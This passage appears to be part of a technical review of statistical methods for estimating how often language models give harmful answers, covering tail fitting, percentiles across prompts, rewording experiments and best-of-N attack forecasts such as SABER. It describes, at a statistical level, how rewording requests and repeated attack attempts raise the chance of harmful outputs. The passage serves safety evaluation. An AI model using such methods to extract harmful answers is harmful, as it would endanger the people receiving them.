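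Pr(X > u + y) ≈ Pr(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how large the excesses are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail declines. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme scores are more common than under exponential decline. A negative ξ means that the tail ends at a maximum score of u + σ/|ξ|.

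Suppose that scores are on a scale with no upper limit, 5% of responses exceed u, and σ is 1. The shape then makes a large difference to how many responses exceed u + 5:

| Shape ξ | Share of responses above u + 5 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,150 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 640 |

The shape is hard to estimate because the estimate uses only the excesses. With m excesses, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√m. A sample of 1,000 responses has 50 scores above its 95th percentile, so if the true shape is 0, the standard error is 0.14. A 95% interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28, and the estimated share above u + 5 could range from zero to 1 in 450.

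Harm scores also violate the theorem's conditions. A five-step scale is not continuous, and a yes/no judge gives no tail to fit. More fundamentally, harmful answers may form a separate cluster. If a sample contains only refusals and vague replies, the fitted curve describes how the vague replies vary and can't show that the model occasionally gives complete instructions.

### Zhou's test of tail shape

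Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail's shape could distinguish models that other summaries could not. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each wrote one response to each of 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored each response from 0 to 1. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the tail is of scores across prompts, not across repeated responses to the same prompt.

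Zhou set out the rules before the full run. Two models counted as comparable only if their means and their tail averages over the worst 10% were both nearly equal. This required the whole 95% confidence interval for each difference to fall within a set tolerance. There were three further checks:

- **Enough data:** at least 500 scores above the threshold for each model.
- **Good fit:** no significant departure from the generalized Pareto distribution.
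- **Stability:** a change of less than 0.05 in the shape when the threshold moved up or down by two percentile points.

A pair of models that passed these checks would support the claim if their shape parameters differed by more than 0.10 and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 excesses per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many.

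The checks revealed three misleading results. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou compared Qwen 2.5 3B with the same model with its input disturbed by random noise. The estimated shape parameters were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. In the full run they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. Each pilot estimate used only 100 excesses, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference. The goodness-of-fit test had not indicated a problem.

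The next problem was that the scores can't exceed 1, so they can't have a truly heavy tail. Yet with the threshold at the 95th percentile, all four models' scores appeared to have one, and the distribution fitted badly for three of the models. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

| Model | Shape of original scores, threshold at 95th percentile | Shape of converted scores, threshold at 99th percentile |
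|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.210 | −0.179 |

After the conversion, the distribution fitted all four models and the heavy tails disappeared. The two columns also use different thresholds, which greatly affects the shape estimated from the original scores. Mistral Nemo's shape went from 1.21 at the 95th percentile to −1.01 at the 99th, where many of its scores were crowded just below 1. Zhou proves that such crowding pushes the estimate towards −1. The positive values probably arose because most scores were tiny, so scores above the 95th percentile could be many times larger than that threshold before reaching the ceiling, much as in a heavy tail.

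Converting the classifier's scores to log-odds changes what the shape means, because the shape then describes the tail of the log-odds. Percentiles don't have this problem, because the conversion keeps the scores in the same order.

The third misleading result depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at each percentile from the 95th to the 99th. At the 97th, the shape estimates for Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 0.139, their confidence intervals did not overlap, and the comparison passed every check except stability. Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's shape estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved. An evaluator who had tried only the 97th percentile could have reported the difference as a real finding.

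### What the negative result covers

No pair passed all the checks at any threshold, but this is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ. In the main comparison, at the 99th percentile, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B were similar enough in mean and tail average to test the claim. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Zhou reports only that the one available pair showed no sufficiently large effect.

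The test also had little power. In simulations with about 1,500 excesses per model, a true difference of 0.10 passed the test about 46% of the time. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave 300 excesses, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's rule requires. Zhou chose the 99th percentile as the threshold after seeing the data, because it was the only one at which the distribution fitted all four models.

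Zhou also rescored the responses by how improbable they were under Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the four models, but the generalized Pareto distribution fitted none of the four sets of scores. The highest scores went to oddities such as code and website boilerplate, so the tail of these scores had little to do with harm.

Zhou's conclusion concerns the shape parameter and isn't evidence against using percentiles or tail averages, which an evaluator can estimate without fitting a curve. For data like these, Zhou recommends the tail averages that Nitsure and colleagues use. The study also didn't test repeated responses to one prompt. Estimating the shape that precisely for a single prompt would take about 30,000 responses, and that sample should already contain about three examples of a 1-in-10,000 answer.

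## From one prompt to many prompts and many users

Even an exact percentile describes only the responses to one prompt, but developers have to make decisions about models that will receive many prompts from many people. An evaluator who combines prompts can get very different percentiles from the same responses, depending on the order of the calculation.

### Average the percentiles or pool the responses

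An evaluator might test a model on two prompts, using a judge that scores each response 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The model never responds harmfully to the first prompt but does so 8% of the time to the second. The 95th percentiles for the two prompts are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. But if the evaluator puts equal numbers of responses to both prompts in one list, 4% of the list is harmful and its 95th percentile is 0. Both results are correct, but the first averages the percentiles of individual prompts, while the second is the percentile of all responses combined.

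| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompts' 95th percentiles | 0.5 | For what share of prompts are more than 5% of responses harmful? |
| 95th percentile of the pooled responses | 0 | Are more than 5% of all responses harmful? (0 means no) |
| 95th percentile of the prompts' harm rates | 8% | What harm rate do at least 95% of prompts not exceed? |
| Mean harm, in either order | 4% | How often does a randomly chosen prompt get a harmful response? |

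The pooled percentile always lies between the lowest and highest percentiles of the individual prompts, but it can be anywhere in that range. With graded scores, the average of the percentiles is also harder to interpret. An average of 0.5 could mean that the 95th percentile is 0.5 for every prompt, or that it is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The share of prompts whose 95th percentile exceeds a stated score is clearer.

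Pooled results depend on the mix of prompts. If 90% of requests used the second prompt, the pooled harm rate would be 7.2% and the pooled percentile would be 1. Ordinary traffic lowers the pooled percentile instead. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for something harmful and the model always complies. Only 0.1% of its responses are harmful, so even the 99th percentile is 0.

### Percentiles from one response per prompt

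An evaluator who draws one response to each of many prompts gets a sample from the pooled distribution, which weights each prompt equally. The percentiles and tail averages in two 2026 papers come from samples like this.

Each tail average that Abhishek and colleagues report in SHARP covers about 45 responses, all to different prompts. Suppose a model gave a harmful response 5% of the time to every prompt. Most of its worst 45 responses would be harmful, and in a second run the worst 45 would come mostly from different prompts. A model that always responded harmfully to the same 45 prompts and never to the others would have a similar tail average. If harmful responses score 1 and others score 0, the within-prompt 95th percentile would be 0 for all of the first model's prompts, but 1 for 45 of the second's.

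Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the randomness of responses. In their analysis, differences between prompts explain 25.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between models explain 13.9%. The other 60% combines randomness with the models' different reactions to particular prompts. Separating the two would require several responses from each model to the same prompt.

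GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth in their table by both the mean and the tail average, although they also present the two as a pair whose order changes between these measures. The confidence interval for the difference in tail averages includes zero.

The percentiles that Entesari and Fazlyab report also come from single responses to different prompts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B in nine ways on a sentiment task, after mixing in one harmful example for every two or more ordinary ones. At the highest level of contamination, ranking the nine methods by harm rate gives the same order as ranking them by 95th percentile, except that two methods with percentiles of 0.925 and 0.928 swap places. The percentile therefore added little to that comparison, although, as noted earlier, the two measures gave conflicting results on the effect of training on safe responses.

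Their training method limits increases in loss, not harm scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a prewritten safe reply, so a rise of 0.1, the limit they set, means the model has become about 10% less likely to give exactly that reply. The loss is calculated for one prompt, but it doesn't measure how harmful the model's other replies are.

### Choosing a percentile by exposure

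If scores vary continuously, an average of one out of k independent responses scores above the (1 − 1/k) quantile. For 20 responses, that quantile is the 95th percentile.

| Responses to the prompt | Percentile that one response exceeds on average | Responses expected above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95th | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9th | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999th | 50,000 |

The right percentile to report depends on the decision. The 95th percentile may suit an evaluator who wants to know what one person could get in 20 attempts. But if users will send the prompt a million times, the 95th percentile doesn't measure how harmful the worst 50,000 responses are.

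Even the matching percentile is not a safe upper limit. The chance that at least one of k responses exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, or about 63% when k is large. To reduce that chance to 5% for a million responses, the evaluator would need the score that only about one response in 20 million exceeds. Ordinary sampling can't estimate a score that rarely exceeded, and importance sampling has the weaknesses described earlier.

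The expected number of harmful responses is a good approximation of the chance of getting at least one only when the expected number is well below 1. Angell and colleagues use this approximation for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The expected number is then 1, but the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. On 37% of days there would be no harmful response, and on 26% there would be two or more.

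### When the mean is the better guide

The expected number of harmful responses is the number of responses multiplied by the mean harm rate, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs in actual use. This holds however unevenly the harm is spread over prompts. If one model has a mean harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and another has a rate of 1 in 100,000, both are almost certain to give at least one harmful response in a million, but the first should give about 100 and the second about 10.

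This count is the best guide when each harmful response causes separate harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to different patients. It is less useful when the first complete answer causes most of the harm. Someone with working instructions for a weapon can copy them, so the next 99 answers may add little harm.

The mean rate can also be enough to find the chance of at least one harmful response. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts on freshly drawn requests with repeated attempts on one request. When each attempt uses a freshly drawn request, the chance depends only on the mean rate.

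The two prompts from the start of this section have harm rates of 0 and 8%. If 50 people each choose one of them at random and send it once, the chance that at least one person gets a harmful response is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. If one person chooses a prompt at random and sends it 50 times, the chance is 49%, because half the time that person has picked the prompt that never produces a harmful response. To assess the risk from a persistent user, an evaluator needs to know how harm rates vary across prompts.

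### The same request in other words

Real users rarely send the evaluator's exact prompt. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biological hazards, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the harm rate of every version by importance sampling.

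Ordinary rewording moved the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes:

| Model | Harm rate, original wording | Harm rate, most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

With a harm threshold of 0.75, these estimates put each model's 95th percentile below 0.75 for the original wording and at 0.75 or 1 for the rewording. On another question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most harmful rewording raised Llama's rate from 0.00001% to 0.14%. The 95th percentile would not show this ten-thousandfold increase, because both rates are far below 5%.

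The lowest of these figures are very uncertain, and choosing the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 ordinary responses to each version of 100 requests. Llama gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the rewording that had the highest estimate. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen, so errors in the estimates do not fully explain the effect.

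The comparison is between one original prompt and the worst of 25 rewordings, so it doesn't show that rewording usually makes a response more harmful. Some rewordings made the request sound milder. One replaced "spy on people" with "monitor individuals", and another left out the user's wish to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. Part of the effect may come from these changes in meaning, though real users may well phrase their requests mildly too.

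A percentile measured on one wording can therefore badly misrepresent the underlying request. Suppose a request has 25 common wordings, and a model complies 45% of the time with one and never with the other 24. An evaluator who picks one wording at random has a 96% chance of finding a 95th percentile of 0, no matter how many responses they draw. Pooling all 25 wordings still gives a 95th percentile of 0, because the pooled harm rate is 1.8%, below the 5% needed to raise it. But a user who tries each wording once has a 45% chance of getting a harmful answer.

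With a budget of 1,000 responses, the evaluator would do better to draw 40 for each wording than 1,000 for one. Forty responses would almost certainly be enough to expose the bad wording but too few to estimate a 95th percentile precisely, so the evaluator could report each wording's harm rate instead.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Users will also send requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest harm rate among a large number of new prompts from a much smaller test set. Their reasoning resembles the choice of a percentile by exposure, but applies it to prompts instead of responses. Among n prompts, one on average has a harm rate above the (1 − 1/n) quantile of all the prompts' harm rates. The method works as follows:

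1. Estimate the harm rate p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. For the ten highest values of ψ, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each value.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert ψ back into a harm rate.

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts above ψ, the fitted line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign for b.)

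Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a harm rate above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%. Extending the line through these two points gives a rate of 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had never seen a rate above 1% would then have reason to expect much higher rates across more prompts.

Fitting a straight line assumes that ψ has an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution from the previous section with its shape fixed at zero. Fixing the shape avoids the unstable estimates that Zhou found, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail has a different shape. The method also assumes that the ten test prompts with the highest ψ already belong to this tail and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that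 people may find new uses for it.

The experiments tested the method with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of them, p was the probability that a model would write one particular harmful answer, which can be calculated from token probabilities without sampling. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

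Jones and colleagues' forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

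In a smaller test, closer to an ordinary safety evaluation, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful answers were rare, and counted those containing a keyword from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the highest harm rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. But the "true" highest rate was itself an estimate. If 10,000 prompts all had a harm rate of 1%, the highest rate observed in 100 responses to each would probably be 6% or 7%.

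None of the forecasts went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from a test set of 1,000 prompts to a service that receives a billion is a millionfold increase.

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their rewordings. If a share F of the test prompts have harm rates of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the results for the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The formula also puts the chance of exceeding the highest rate in the test set at zero, and this is the case that Jones and colleagues try to forecast.

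### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts per request rather than to more prompts. Their method, SABER, uses 100 attempts on each request to predict the share of requests that will yield at least one harmful response within 1,000 attempts.

Estimating a request's chance of producing a harmful response in 1,000 attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, where p is its observed harm rate, gives forecasts that are too low. If a request produced no harmful responses in 100 attempts, its observed rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never produce one. A single harmful response in 100 attempts raises the forecast to almost 100%. Across all requests, the formula therefore predicts roughly the share that have already produced a harmful response.

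SABER instead assumes that the requests' harm rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given a request's harm rate, the number of harmful responses in 100 attempts is binomial. Feng and colleagues choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. In this Beta-Binomial model, a request that has produced no harmful responses so far may still have a small positive harm rate.

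For large N, the share of requests that have produced no harmful response after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If A is the observed at-least-once rate after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives a mean harm rate of 9%. About 74% of requests yield a harmful response within 100 attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the share of requests with no harmful response by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That share falls from 26% to about 11%, so the forecast is 89%. With a yes/no judge, the average within-prompt 95th percentile would be 0.45 if each request were a single fixed prompt, because 45% of the harm rates are above 5%. This average alone would not determine the forecast, which depends mainly on how many requests have harm rates close to zero.

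The main test used 159 HarmBench requests and 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. SABER's forecasts of the at-least-once rate in 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the actual rate was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the baseline 63.4%. SABER's largest error was 6 points. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so it still tended to understate the risk. In further tests, its average error grew from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 with only 40.

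Each attempt in these experiments draws a new version of the request as well as a new response. The harm rates in the model therefore reflect both the wording and the randomness of responses, so they can't give the percentile for any fixed prompt.

A beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually produce a harmful response. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests never do, but 100 attempts provide little evidence about how many such requests there are. A request with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 will almost always produce no harmful responses in 100 attempts, just like a request with a rate of zero, but over a million attempts it is almost certain to produce at least one.
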